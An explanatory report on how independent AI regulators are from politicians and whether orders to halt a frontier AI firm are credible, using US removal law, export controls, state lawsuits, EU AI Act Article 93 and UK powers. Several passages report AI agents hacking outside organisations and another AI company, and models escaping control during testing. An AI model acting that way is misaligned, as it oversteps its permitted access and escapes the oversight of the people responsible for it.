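# Political control of AI regulators and the credibility of orders to stop a leading AI firm

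## What makes a regulator independent, and why would it matter for an order to stop?

A halt order is a binding government instruction to stop developing, releasing or offering an AI model, in whole or in part. The United States issued one in June 2026, when it made Anthropic, a leading AI developer, take two models offline for about 18 days. The official who issues such an order works under a president or minister who also cares about growth, military strength and the next election. Political control is how the president or minister steers the official's agency, through appointment, dismissal, budget, instructions and review of its decisions. Formal independence is the agency's legal protection from these forms of control. The strength of that protection affects whether an AI firm should expect a halt order at all, and whether it should expect one only when its conduct warrants it.

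### Who can compel and who can only advise

A regulator has legal powers to license firms, fine them or give them orders, and a firm that ignores it can end up in court. A safety institute, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) or its American counterpart, tests advanced AI models and advises on them but cannot order a firm to do anything. A ministry, which Americans call a department, carries out the current government's policy under a minister or secretary whom the head of government can normally dismiss at will.

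These categories overlap. The US Commerce Department is a ministry in this sense, but it also has a power to compel, because its Bureau of Industry and Security decides which exports need a licence. The handbook chapter *The independence of regulatory authorities* (2010) reserves the word "independent" for regulators outside the direct control of elected politicians. Whether a body can bind an AI firm is therefore a separate question from whether a president or minister can bind that body. If an independent safety institute has no power to compel, a firm could release a model even after the institute published an alarming test result. A ministry with full powers could block the release, but only if its minister wanted to.

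### The features that add up to independence

American lawyers long treated agencies as either independent or not, usually depending on whether the president needs a reason to dismiss the agency's head. Datla and Revesz (2013), in *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)*, tested this view by searching the statutes of 81 federal agencies for seven features that people associate with independence. No feature appeared in every agency that people call independent. Thirteen agencies had none of the features, four had all seven, and the other 64 had some. Datla and Revesz concluded that agencies fall on a spectrum of independence.

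The best-known feature of an independent regulator is removal protection, a rule that the president may dismiss an official only for stated causes, typically "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Twenty-three of the 81 agencies had such a clause. The president can still dismiss an official under such a clause, but the dismissal is more visible and easier to challenge in court, which makes it politically riskier. The exact meaning of these causes was uncertain in 2013 because the Supreme Court had never defined them, and a later US ruling on dismissals bears on how much protection such clauses still give.

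Fixed terms can delay a new president's control of a regulator. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telecoms, has five members on staggered five-year terms. If everyone serves a full term, a new president needs three years to appoint a majority. But members leave early, often when the other party wins the White House. Datla and Revesz cite a study of 1945 to 1970 that found turnover was twice as fast in a president's first twelve months as later.

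Spreading the decision over several members, with a cap on how many may come from one party, makes it harder for a president to capture the whole body at once. It also makes the body slower, which is a serious drawback if the danger is developing quickly. A president who dislikes what the agency might do can also obstruct it by leaving the other party's seats empty. If the agency loses its quorum this way, it can't order anyone to stop. The president can usually demote the chair at will, though not remove them from the body, and the chair typically controls the staff and the agenda.

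A regulator's independence also depends on how it is funded. Most US agencies send their budget requests through the White House's Office of Management and Budget. Some are allowed to send the same request to Congress at the same time, so that legislators can see what the White House cut, and a few raise their own funds. But independence can hurt an agency's budget, because presidential support helps it win money. Between 1970 and 1976, budgets grew by an average of 12% at regulators under presidential control and 5% at independent ones.

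The power to bring and defend lawsuits may matter more for a halt order than any of this. The Justice Department conducts the US government's litigation by default, and an agency that depends on it cannot turn to another lawyer. The department sometimes declines to bring a case or gives up an appeal. If the administration stopped defending a halt order, an AI firm challenging it could therefore win without persuading a judge.

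Two further protections concern the decision itself. Presidents since Nixon have run some form of central review of agency rules, usually through executive orders, which are written instructions to the executive branch that the next president can revoke alone. As of 2013, presidents had declined to put independent agencies through the full cost-benefit part of that review, though Datla and Revesz thought they legally could. They treat central review as a further means of control over agencies. Their seventh feature is the power to decide individual cases in formal, court-like proceedings. Once such a proceeding starts, the law forbids interested outsiders to lobby the decision-maker privately about its merits, and a court can throw out a decision tainted by such contact.

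Counting features gives each one equal weight, though some surely matter more than others. Selin (2013) instead used a statistical model to weigh them in *What Makes an Agency Independent?*, a working paper that became Selin (2015) under the same title. Selin coded 50 features of 321 agencies and bureaus and estimated two scores for each body. The first measures legal limits on who may run the agency and how they may lose the job. The second measures how far the agency's decisions escape political review. Both scores have an average of zero, and one unit is a standard deviation.

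| Body | Features out of seven (Datla and Revesz) | Limits on choosing its leaders (Selin) | Freedom from review (Selin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve (central bank) | 6 | 1.87 | 3.82 |
| Federal Trade Commission (competition and consumer protection) | 6 | 0.85 | 2.34 |
| Commerce Department | 0 | −0.31 | 0.49 |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (part of Commerce) | not counted | 0.19 | −0.15 |
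| Bureau of Industry and Security (part of Commerce) | not counted | −0.70 | −0.45 |

The bottom two rows matter most for AI because the American safety institute began inside the standards institute, and the Bureau of Industry and Security handles export licences. Neither agency has much insulation from politics on either measure. These are 2013 estimates with wide margins of error, but the gap between the bureau and the Federal Reserve is far too large for those margins to explain.

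An agency can score low on the first measure and high on the second. The head of the Federal Aviation Administration has no removal protection, so the agency scores −0.79 on the first, but its decisions largely bypass political review, so it scores 2.08 on the second. Selin compared both scores with a 2007–08 survey in which federal executives rated the White House's influence over their agencies' policy from 0 to 4. Across 86 agencies, greater freedom from review was associated with less perceived influence. The predicted rating was 3.7 for an agency structured like the White House drug-policy office and 2.5 for one structured like the Federal Reserve. Limits on choosing leaders made no measurable difference. Removal protection may still matter because, as Selin notes, a president who has put loyal people in charge has no need to interfere, so the staff would see no interference. The results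 suggest that anyone judging a possible halt order should ask who reviews it before it goes out, as well as who can fire the person signing it.

A regulator's independence also depends on more than law. Datla and Revesz describe how the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission resigned in 1960 at President Eisenhower's request, though he insisted he had done nothing improper. But a Comptroller of the Currency (a bank regulator who was then a Treasury employee) successfully ignored a presidential directive, partly because the president would have had to explain a dismissal to Congress.

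### Why a government might want to tie its own hands

The main argument for insulating an agency comes from economics. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government that picks the best available action at each moment can do worse than one that sticks to a rule. This can happen even when the government is well informed and far-sighted and everyone agrees on its goal, because people plan around what they expect it to do.

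One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. Once houses exist, though, the sensible thing is to protect them with dams and levees. People expect this, so they build, and the government pays for the levees. If the government could have convincingly promised never to build dams or levees there, rational people would have lived somewhere else.

The mathematics is short. Take two periods. The government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, private people choose actions x₁ and x₂, and S measures how well society does. People's choices follow from policy through the functions X₁ and X₂, and the first-period choice x₁ already depends on the π₂ they expect. When the second period arrives, x₁ is in the past, so a government doing its best from there chooses π₂ to satisfy

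(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

The best plan as seen from the start has one more term on the left-hand side:

(∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)].

The first factor is the effect of expected later policy on earlier behaviour. The term in brackets is how much that behaviour matters to society. If either is zero, deciding case by case loses nothing.

The amount of safety work an AI firm does before releasing a model probably depends on whether it expects the government to halt the model after a breach. A government gains from a leading AI firm's success through tax revenue, jobs, military capability and standing against rival countries. By the time a breach comes to light, customers depend on the model, perhaps including the government's own offices. Sparing the firm, maybe in exchange for some promises, will often look like the best choice at that point. The firm can expect this, so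 it does less safety work at the start.

The temptation is weaker when a model is visibly causing a disaster, because nearly any politician will want it switched off, and no special arrangement is needed. The argument applies when the evidence is good enough to meet the stated grounds for a halt, but the harm might not happen and stopping would certainly cause losses. Many of the AI cases people worry about seem to be like this.

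One solution is an independent agency. *Same, But Different* (Gilardi 2007) notes that this is odd, because politicians normally delegate to someone who shares their goals, which political scientists call the ally principle. To gain credibility, they have to choose someone who does not, and this works only if the agency is unaffected when the government changes its mind and the government cannot influence its decisions. Central banks are the standard example. *What does it mean for an agency to be independent?*, an explainer from the advocacy group Protect Democracy, defends the Federal Reserve's insulation on the ground that politicians are always tempted to run a loose monetary policy and leave the inflation for later.

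Governments do seem to think this way about regulators. Gilardi, in *Delegation in the Regulatory State*, compared 17 countries and seven sectors and found that governments delegated more when they needed to make their regulatory promises believable. They also delegated to make their policies harder for successors to change, a motive that Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, traces to the fear of losing office to a coalition with other preferences. This is evidence about why governments create such agencies, but it doesn't show whether the agencies stop firms that a minister would have spared.

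A government that can't commit itself to halting a firm may be equally unable to commit itself to leaving the agency alone, since it could rewrite the statute or cut the agency's budget in the week the order is due. The case for delegation therefore rests on interference being politically harder, slower and more visible than quietly declining to act, which depends on the country. Where several parties or chambers must agree before policy can change, Gilardi found less need to delegate in the first place. But such vetoes may make policy stable without making it credible, a distinction that *The limits of delegation* draws for monetary policy. A veto that prevents a president from cancelling a halt order could also prevent anyone from issuing one.

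### The case for leaving politicians in charge

Many people think elected leaders should control these decisions. Lewis and Selin, in *Political Control and the Forms of Agency Independence*, start from the premise that agency policy is legitimate only if elected officials can hold the agency to account. The conservative Heritage Foundation (2019) complains that presidents elected on promises of regulatory change are routinely obstructed by agencies they barely control. A halt order could take away a product that millions of people use, and voters can punish a president for a mistaken order but not a commissioner with five years left to serve.

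Independence does not guarantee good judgement. Datla and Revesz recount that by the 1960s independent agencies were showing the same faults as ordinary departments, including poor decisions and capture, in which the regulated industry comes to steer its regulator. Long terms build expertise but also give interest groups more time to influence the same few people. An agency overseeing a handful of very rich AI companies would be an attractive target for capture.

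The case for independence arguably depends most on whether people agree about when a halt is warranted. Kydland and Prescott assume a fixed goal that everyone shares, and on that assumption a government that spares a firm is giving in to temptation. But if one party thinks a certain risk justifies stopping a model, and a party that disagrees wins an election, a change of policy may be what voters asked for. The democratic case for political control is therefore strong when the issue is what the grounds for a halt should be, but much weaker when those grounds are already law and a minister wants an exception for one company.

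### Three tests, and what they are worth to a firm

A halt order is credible if it passes three tests. Firms must expect the regulator to issue it when its stated grounds are met, expect the order to survive pressure and lawsuits, and expect the regulator not to issue it when those grounds are not met.

An invented example shows how the first two combine. Suppose a halt would cost a firm $2 billion. If the firm breaches the rules, the agency detects the breach with probability 0.8, the government then allows the agency to act with probability 0.25, and the agency wins in court with probability 0.9. If each probability is conditional on the step before it, the chance of an effective halt is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the expected cost of a breach is 0.18 × $2 billion = $360 million. If the chance that the agency may act rises to 0.9 and nothing else changes, the chance of a halt becomes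 0.648 and the expected cost $1.296 billion. A firm that cared only about expected cost would spend $500 million on safety to avoid the breach in the second case but not in the first.

If lobbying cut the chance of permission in the first case from 0.25 to 0.10, the firm's expected cost would fall by $216 million, so it would be rational for the firm to spend up to that much on lobbying. Pressure can also work after the order is issued. If its allies got the halt lifted a quarter of the way through, and the cost rose evenly with time, the firm's expected cost would fall from $360 million to $90 million.

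The third test enters because a firm compares breaching with complying, and complying may not keep it safe. Let C be the cost of a halt, p the chance of one after a breach and q the chance of one without a breach. A breach costs the firm pC on average. Compliance costs qC plus whatever the firm spends on safety. So the firm gains by complying only if the safety work costs less than

C × (p − q).

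The calculation so far assumed that q, the chance that a compliant firm faces an order that sticks, was zero. Suppose instead that the government sometimes halts firms for unrelated reasons, such as a political quarrel, and q is 0.10. The incentive to comply falls from $1.296 billion to $1.096 billion with the freer agency, and from $360 million to $160 million with the agency that needs permission. With the second agency, the incentive would be zero if q reached 0.18. The firm would still fear the government, but following the safety rules would not lower its chance of a halt.

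## Who has the legal power to order an AI firm to stop?

As of December 2026, none of the US Congress, the European Union and the British Parliament had passed a law specifically for stopping the training of a dangerous AI model. A US official who wants to stop it must use a power that lawmakers created for another purpose, such as controlling exports or protecting consumers. The EU has a power made for AI, but it covers models on the market. In the United States, the powers that can be used quickly belong to officials whom the president can dismiss at will. The president cannot dismiss state attorneys general, but they must persuade a judge before they can stop a firm.

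| Power | Who signs | What they must show | Speed | Reach | Who can overrule or dismiss the signer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Commerce Secretary or a deputy | A security concern, such as weapons development; no public finding | Same day | Foreigners' access to a model or its weights | President, at will; courts on narrow grounds |
| US emergency economic powers | President | A declared emergency over a largely foreign threat | Same day | Dealings in which a foreigner has an interest | Courts; Congress, if it can beat a veto |
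| Defense Production Act | President or a delegate | A national defence need | Days | Contracts and resources; no clear power over release | President, at will; courts |
| Federal Trade Commission | Commissioners, or a federal judge at their request | An unfair or deceptive practice | Weeks in court, often over a year in-house | Sale, safety claims, sometimes the model itself | Courts; the president's power to dismiss commissioners is contested |
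| State attorney general's suit | State judge | A breach of state law | Weeks to years | Possibly training, release and access | Higher courts; voters can remove most attorneys general |
| Private suit in California | State judge | A breach of state law and a loss to the plaintiff | Months to years | Possibly training, release and access | Higher courts |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | That the step is "necessary and appropriate" | Usually weeks or more | Release and access in the EU | EU courts; the European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission |
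| UK Online Safety Act | High Court judge, at the request of the regulator Ofcom | A continuing breach of online safety duties | Weeks to months | British access to some services | Higher courts; ministers can remove Ofcom's board members for stated causes |
| UK emergency regulations | The monarch on ministers' advice, or a senior minister | An emergency that existing law may not meet | Same day | Potentially anything | Parliament, within seven days; courts |

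### Powers held by the president and the cabinet

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department control over civilian technology that also has military uses. Without public rulemaking, Commerce can send a single company an is-informed letter, which tells the company that it now needs an export licence. The government does not publish these letters. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to American firms that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

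The order that Anthropic received on 12 June 2026 was much broader. It cut off every foreign national, including those living in the United States, from the two models that Anthropic then took offline. The government published neither the order nor its legal basis. Just Security inferred that the 2018 act was the most likely basis, because news reports named Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as the sender.

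American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. A restriction on foreigners can therefore shut down a whole product, because a company that can't tell which of its users are foreign may have to close it to everyone. Lawyers dispute whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The act doesn't stop Americans from training a model, but leading AI firms employ many foreign researchers, and an order barring them from the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) could slow training badly.

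An is-informed letter is also hard to fight in court. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that companies normally use to challenge an unreasonable agency decision. A firm would have to argue that Commerce violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside its powers. The letter is much easier to undo politically, because the president can tell the secretary to withdraw it and needs nobody else's approval. Its secrecy is also a problem, because other firms that never learn the grounds for the letter can't avoid a similar one by behaving better.

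The president can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 about as quickly. The president declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad, and can then block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest. The act fits a Chinese app better than an American model that is dangerous in itself, though a president could point to foreign hackers who use the model. The act also exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 two federal judges relied partly on that exemption to block the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. An AI firm would surely argue that its model's answers are information too. Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution, but the president can veto it, so in practice ending one takes two-thirds of both houses.

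The Defense Production Act of 1950 is poorly suited to stopping an AI firm because Congress wrote it to secure production. It lets the president require companies to put defence contracts first, and to allocate materials, services and facilities as national defence requires. An administration might try to allocate a firm's computing power to government work, leaving too little for a training run. But the act limits control over the civilian market to materials that the president finds scarce and essential to defence, and a court might well see such an order as a pretext. The act is more useful for getting information. President Biden used it in his 2023 executive order on AI to make developers report their training runs and safety tests.

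### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC enforces a general ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A firm that advertised a model as safe while knowing otherwise could be guilty of deception. The test for unfairness is stricter, requiring that a practice cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The words "likely to cause" let the commission act before anyone is hurt. The word "consumers" is harder to apply to AI, because if a model helped someone make a weapon, the victims would mostly be people who never used the model.

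The FTC can bring a case before its own administrative judge and then issue an order, which the firm can appeal to a federal court. This process often takes more than a year. The FTC can also ask a federal judge for a temporary injunction, which may take only days or weeks. FTC settlements have covered AI models before. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete face-recognition models that it had built from users' photos without proper consent, and in 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance. Neither firm had the money or the political weight of a leading AI developer.

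The FTC is now investigating such developers. The news came one day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House, according to *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026). *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that the commission had sent formal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi's source said that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and that the commission plans to make executives testify, according to a summary in *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The FTC uses such demands to gather evidence for a possible lawsuit, and the firm can keep training and selling its models in the meantime.

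On paper, the FTC is among the better protected agencies, since its commissioners can be removed only for causes listed in the statute. But in March 2025 President Trump dismissed two of them without citing any of those causes.

### What the states can do

California and New York have both passed laws on advanced AI, but neither law lets an official halt a model. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Developers do not need permission to release a model. If they break the rules, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, compared with $2 billion for the halt in the earlier example.

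New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and provides for penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but legislators dropped that ban in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul. Even these reporting laws face a federal executive order of December 2025 that directs government lawyers to challenge state AI laws.

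Attorneys general get more power from older consumer laws. California's attorney general can ask a court to stop anyone who "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage" in unfair competition (quoted from the attorney general's complaint in an unrelated case, *People v. Hyundai*). Because the law covers anyone who "proposes to engage," the state need not wait for a release. A breach of SB 53 might also count as an unlawful practice under this older law, which would let the state seek an injunction that SB 53 itself doesn't offer, but that argument is untested.

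Florida has gone furthest. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, alleging that the company had misrepresented ChatGPT's safety. A federal judge later sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida then asked for a temporary injunction whose two main terms would bar OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and require it to keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). Uthmeier said he sought the order because the company cannot properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*).

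More than six weeks later, the judge had still not ruled, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Tuoi Tre News. That is slow for an emergency. But after Florida's filing, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The lawsuit may have contributed, though OpenAI had other reasons for caution, since one of its systems had hacked another AI company in July. OpenAI can also end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, which it could not do with a halt order.

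Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. Tuoi Tre News reported that they want financial penalties and an order barring the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. A judge would struggle to enforce that condition, because researchers have no agreed test for alignment. Still, these state cases are among the few legal actions anywhere that target the development of models as well as their release. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, so a president who wanted to protect a firm could not fire the person suing it. But attorneys general have political interests of their own, and many later run for governor.

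### The November 2026 suit to block frontier development

Private groups can ask for the same kind of order. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. They asked the judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, as Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

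The suit relies on the same California law on unfair competition. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- having AI systems improve themselves recursively
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
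- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The plaintiffs also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the health or comfort of the community at large.

The nonprofits first have to show that they may sue. Since 2004, California has required a private plaintiff under this law to have lost money or property. The nonprofits argue that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats from AI. That argument has a fair chance of succeeding, because the California Supreme Court accepted a similar one from a doctors' association in 2023.

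Winning on the merits looks harder. Much of the complaint consists of warnings by the companies' own leaders, such as the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI has a 25% chance of going "really, really badly". The judge would have to stop a particular company's next model, and a forecast about the whole technology does not prove that this model will hurt anyone. The plaintiffs have stronger evidence on hacking, where they can point to actual incidents.

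By 13 November no defendant in the case had filed a response and no court had ruled. If the plaintiffs did win an injunction, its wording could determine whether it took effect quickly. In California an appeal automatically suspends an order that makes a defendant do something, but usually leaves in force an order that only forbids something. A ban on new training might therefore stay in force during an appeal, while an order to withdraw an existing model might be suspended.

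### The European Union's power over models on the market

Only the EU has an explicit legal power to take a general-purpose AI model off the market. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission can enforce such a request under Article 101 by fining a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A very rich firm might choose to pay the fine rather than withdraw its model, at least for a while.

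To demand measures against a risk, the Commission must first evaluate the model and find a "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". A systemic risk is roughly one that could spread widely and do serious harm to, for example, public health or security. Oddly, the clause on withdrawal and recall has no such requirement of its own, only the general condition that the request be "necessary and appropriate". EU courts would still expect the Commission to show that a milder step was not enough.

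*Article 92*, on the AI Act Service Desk's site, lets the Commission gather evidence by appointing independent experts and demanding access to a model, including its source code. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* describes draft rules that would extend this access to the model's weights and the computers that run it. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that carries out evaluations had only 36 staff shortly before these powers began.

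Providers also have the procedural rights in the EU's product-safety rules, under a recital reproduced on the legal-text site Springlex (2024). Those rules normally give a firm at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, except in urgent cases. The AI Office may also open a "structured dialogue" first. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make those promises binding and declare the matter closed. This could fix a problem sooner than a court fight, but it also gives a firm reason to expect a negotiation instead of a withdrawal.

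The AI Office, which does most of this work, is part of the Commission, not an independent agency. The act, as set out in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, defines it as a "function" of the Commission. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, so no prime minister can order the AI Office to spare a firm. But the commissioners also run the EU's trade and industrial policy, and the Commission's president can require any of them to resign. The European Parliament can dismiss the Commission only as a whole, by a two-thirds vote.

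These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan 2026) reported the change as the end of a grace period. Three weeks later the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, after more incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman publicly raised the possibility of a recall. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen 2026), the Commission had not done this over specific incidents before. By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations (Euronews 2026, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*), but none of these steps had restricted a model.

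The investigation may not lead to a restriction either. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers the incidents. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and a model can escape from a test during that period. If the exemption applies, the EU could not use its strongest power until after release, even if the most dangerous behaviour came earlier.

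American pressure is another reason for doubt. In November 2025 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules. A few weeks later the US Trade Representative threatened European service companies with fees and restrictions over the same rules. These threats mainly concerned laws on online platforms and competition. The Commission fined the social network X €120 million between the two threats, so it does not always give way, but recalling an American firm's leading model would be a much bigger step.

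The EU has also softened the AI Act itself. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (高, 2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The amendment did not delay enforcement against providers of general-purpose models, and the consolidated text shows no changes to Article 93. 高 also quotes Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complaining that the EU had learned of OpenAI's July hacking incident from a company blog post. Benifei urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

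### Britain

Britain has no AI statute, and UK AISI cannot order a developer to do anything. Ofcom, the communications regulator, has the closest thing to a halt power in ordinary law, under the Online Safety Act 2023. When a service keeps breaking its duties under the act, Ofcom can ask the High Court for an order against businesses the service depends on. A service restriction order requires payment, advertising or search companies to stop dealing with the service. If that would not be enough, an access restriction order requires internet providers or app stores to block it in Britain. The court can grant interim versions of both orders when the risk of harm is too serious to wait.

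These orders would not stop training or affect users abroad. The act covers search services, pornography sites and services where users share content with each other, so whether it covers a chatbot depends on the chatbot's features. Its duties concern illegal content and the protection of children. If UK AISI found that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, Ofcom could not bring a case on that finding alone.

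Ministers have limited influence over Ofcom. They appoint the chair and other non-executive board members, can dismiss them only on specified grounds, and can set strategic priorities that Ofcom must take into account. They do not decide whether Ofcom goes to court over a particular company.

In an extreme case, ministers could make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. These can cover almost any subject if an emergency is happening or about to happen and existing law may not be enough. The regulations must be proportionate, and they lapse unless Parliament approves them within seven days. They last at most 30 days, after which ministers would have to make new ones to continue the measures. No government used this power even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

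## Can the US president dismiss or direct the officials who would give the order?

Since 29 June 2026 the president has been able to dismiss, without giving a reason, almost any federal official who might order an AI firm to stop. Cabinet members such as the Commerce Secretary could always be dismissed this way. The change affects the commissioners who run bodies such as the FTC, whom Congress had tried to protect from such dismissal. A president can also direct these officials by reviewing their rules, controlling their spending and deciding which legal arguments they may make.

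### From Humphrey to Slaughter

The 1914 law that created the FTC protected its commissioners from dismissal except for listed causes. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative Republican commissioner, without alleging any of them. Humphrey was not a neutral expert. In a separate opinion in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Justice Neil Gorsuch recounts that Humphrey owed the job mainly to party loyalty, and perhaps also to close ties with lumber companies that the FTC had embarrassed.

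Humphrey sued for back pay but died before the case ended, and his executor continued it. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Roosevelt. It reasoned that the FTC acted partly like a legislature and partly like a court, and so exercised none of the president's executive power. Over the following decades Congress set up many more agencies with similar protection.

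In January 2025 the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. President Trump made one of the Republicans, Andrew Ferguson, the chair, and the previous chair, Lina Khan, resigned a few weeks later, as is customary. Trump then needed only the Senate to approve her replacement to have a Republican majority. Before that happened, in March, he dismissed the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

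Slaughter sued and won before a federal judge in July 2025. The appeals court refused to suspend that judgment because the 1935 case concerned the same agency and clause. But in September the Supreme Court let the dismissal take effect while it considered the case. Justice Elena Kagan objected that the president might now "extinguish the agencies' bipartisanship and independence", according to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*. The final ruling came nine months later, but the interim decision had already made the legal protection nearly worthless to a commissioner thinking of signing an unwelcome halt order.

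### The ruling and the dissent

The Court ruled six to three for the president. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, began with Article II of the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one president and requires the president to ensure that the laws are faithfully executed. Since no president can do this alone, Roberts argued that the officers who help must answer to the president, and that they do so only if the president can remove them at will. He also argued that the framers chose a single president over a council so that people would know whom to blame.

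Roberts found support in a debate of 1789. A bill before the First Congress described the Secretary of Foreign Affairs as "removable by the President". Congress removed those words because they might suggest that it was granting this power, and replaced them with wording that assumed the president already had it. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Court relied on the same debate when it upheld the dismissal of a postmaster.

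*Humphrey's Executor* (1935) had avoided applying *Myers* only by treating the FTC as something other than an executive agency. The Court later undermined that description by classing lawsuits to enforce the law (1976) and agency rule-making (1983) as executive functions. Roberts pointed out that the modern FTC writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies in federal court, all under some 80 statutes. The majority therefore held that the FTC's removal protection was unconstitutional and overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*.

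The reasoning applies well beyond the FTC. Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power whenever it "executes" a mandate from Congress "against private parties". An order to halt an AI firm's work clearly fits that description. If Congress created an AI commission that could stop a training run, and gave its members the protection from dismissal that FTC commissioners used to have, the courts would almost certainly strike that protection down. The Court left Congress more room to protect the members of bodies that only investigate and inform.

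Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson. She pointed out that the Constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment. Parliament often restricted the English Crown's power to dismiss officials, so she saw no reason to think that "executive Power" in 1787 included an unlimited right to dismiss them. In her view, the debate of 1789 settled whether the president had a power of removal, but not whether Congress could limit it. In 1887 Congress had given the commission that regulated railways the same removal clause it later gave the FTC, and more than a dozen presidents had accepted such laws.

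The historical dispute no longer matters much to an AI firm, because the majority has settled the law. Sotomayor's practical argument, that other safeguards depended on removal protection, matters more. A president can defeat a rule on party balance by dismissing everyone from the other party, and can also use dismissal to cut short a fixed term. By the time of the ruling, the five-member FTC had two commissioners, both Republicans. The ruling formally abolishes only one of the seven features of independence that Datla and Revesz counted, as they apply to the FTC, but it badly weakens at least two more.

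The judgment covers only the FTC. But in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress, wrote that dozens of agencies have similar or identical clauses, which now appear to be on "precarious legal footing". Sotomayor's list includes the regulators of nuclear power and dangerous consumer products, and the board that investigates chemical disasters.

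The Court did not decide how far the president can control lower-ranking officials. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the majority's language was "exceptionally broad" and noted that it made no exception for civil service protections. Gorsuch adds that the government has separately moved to strip ordinary job protections from tens of thousands of positions. A commissioner or secretary considering a halt order relies on staff to judge whether a model is dangerous, and staff who fear for their jobs may soften an unwelcome finding before the commissioner or secretary sees it.

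### The Federal Reserve exception

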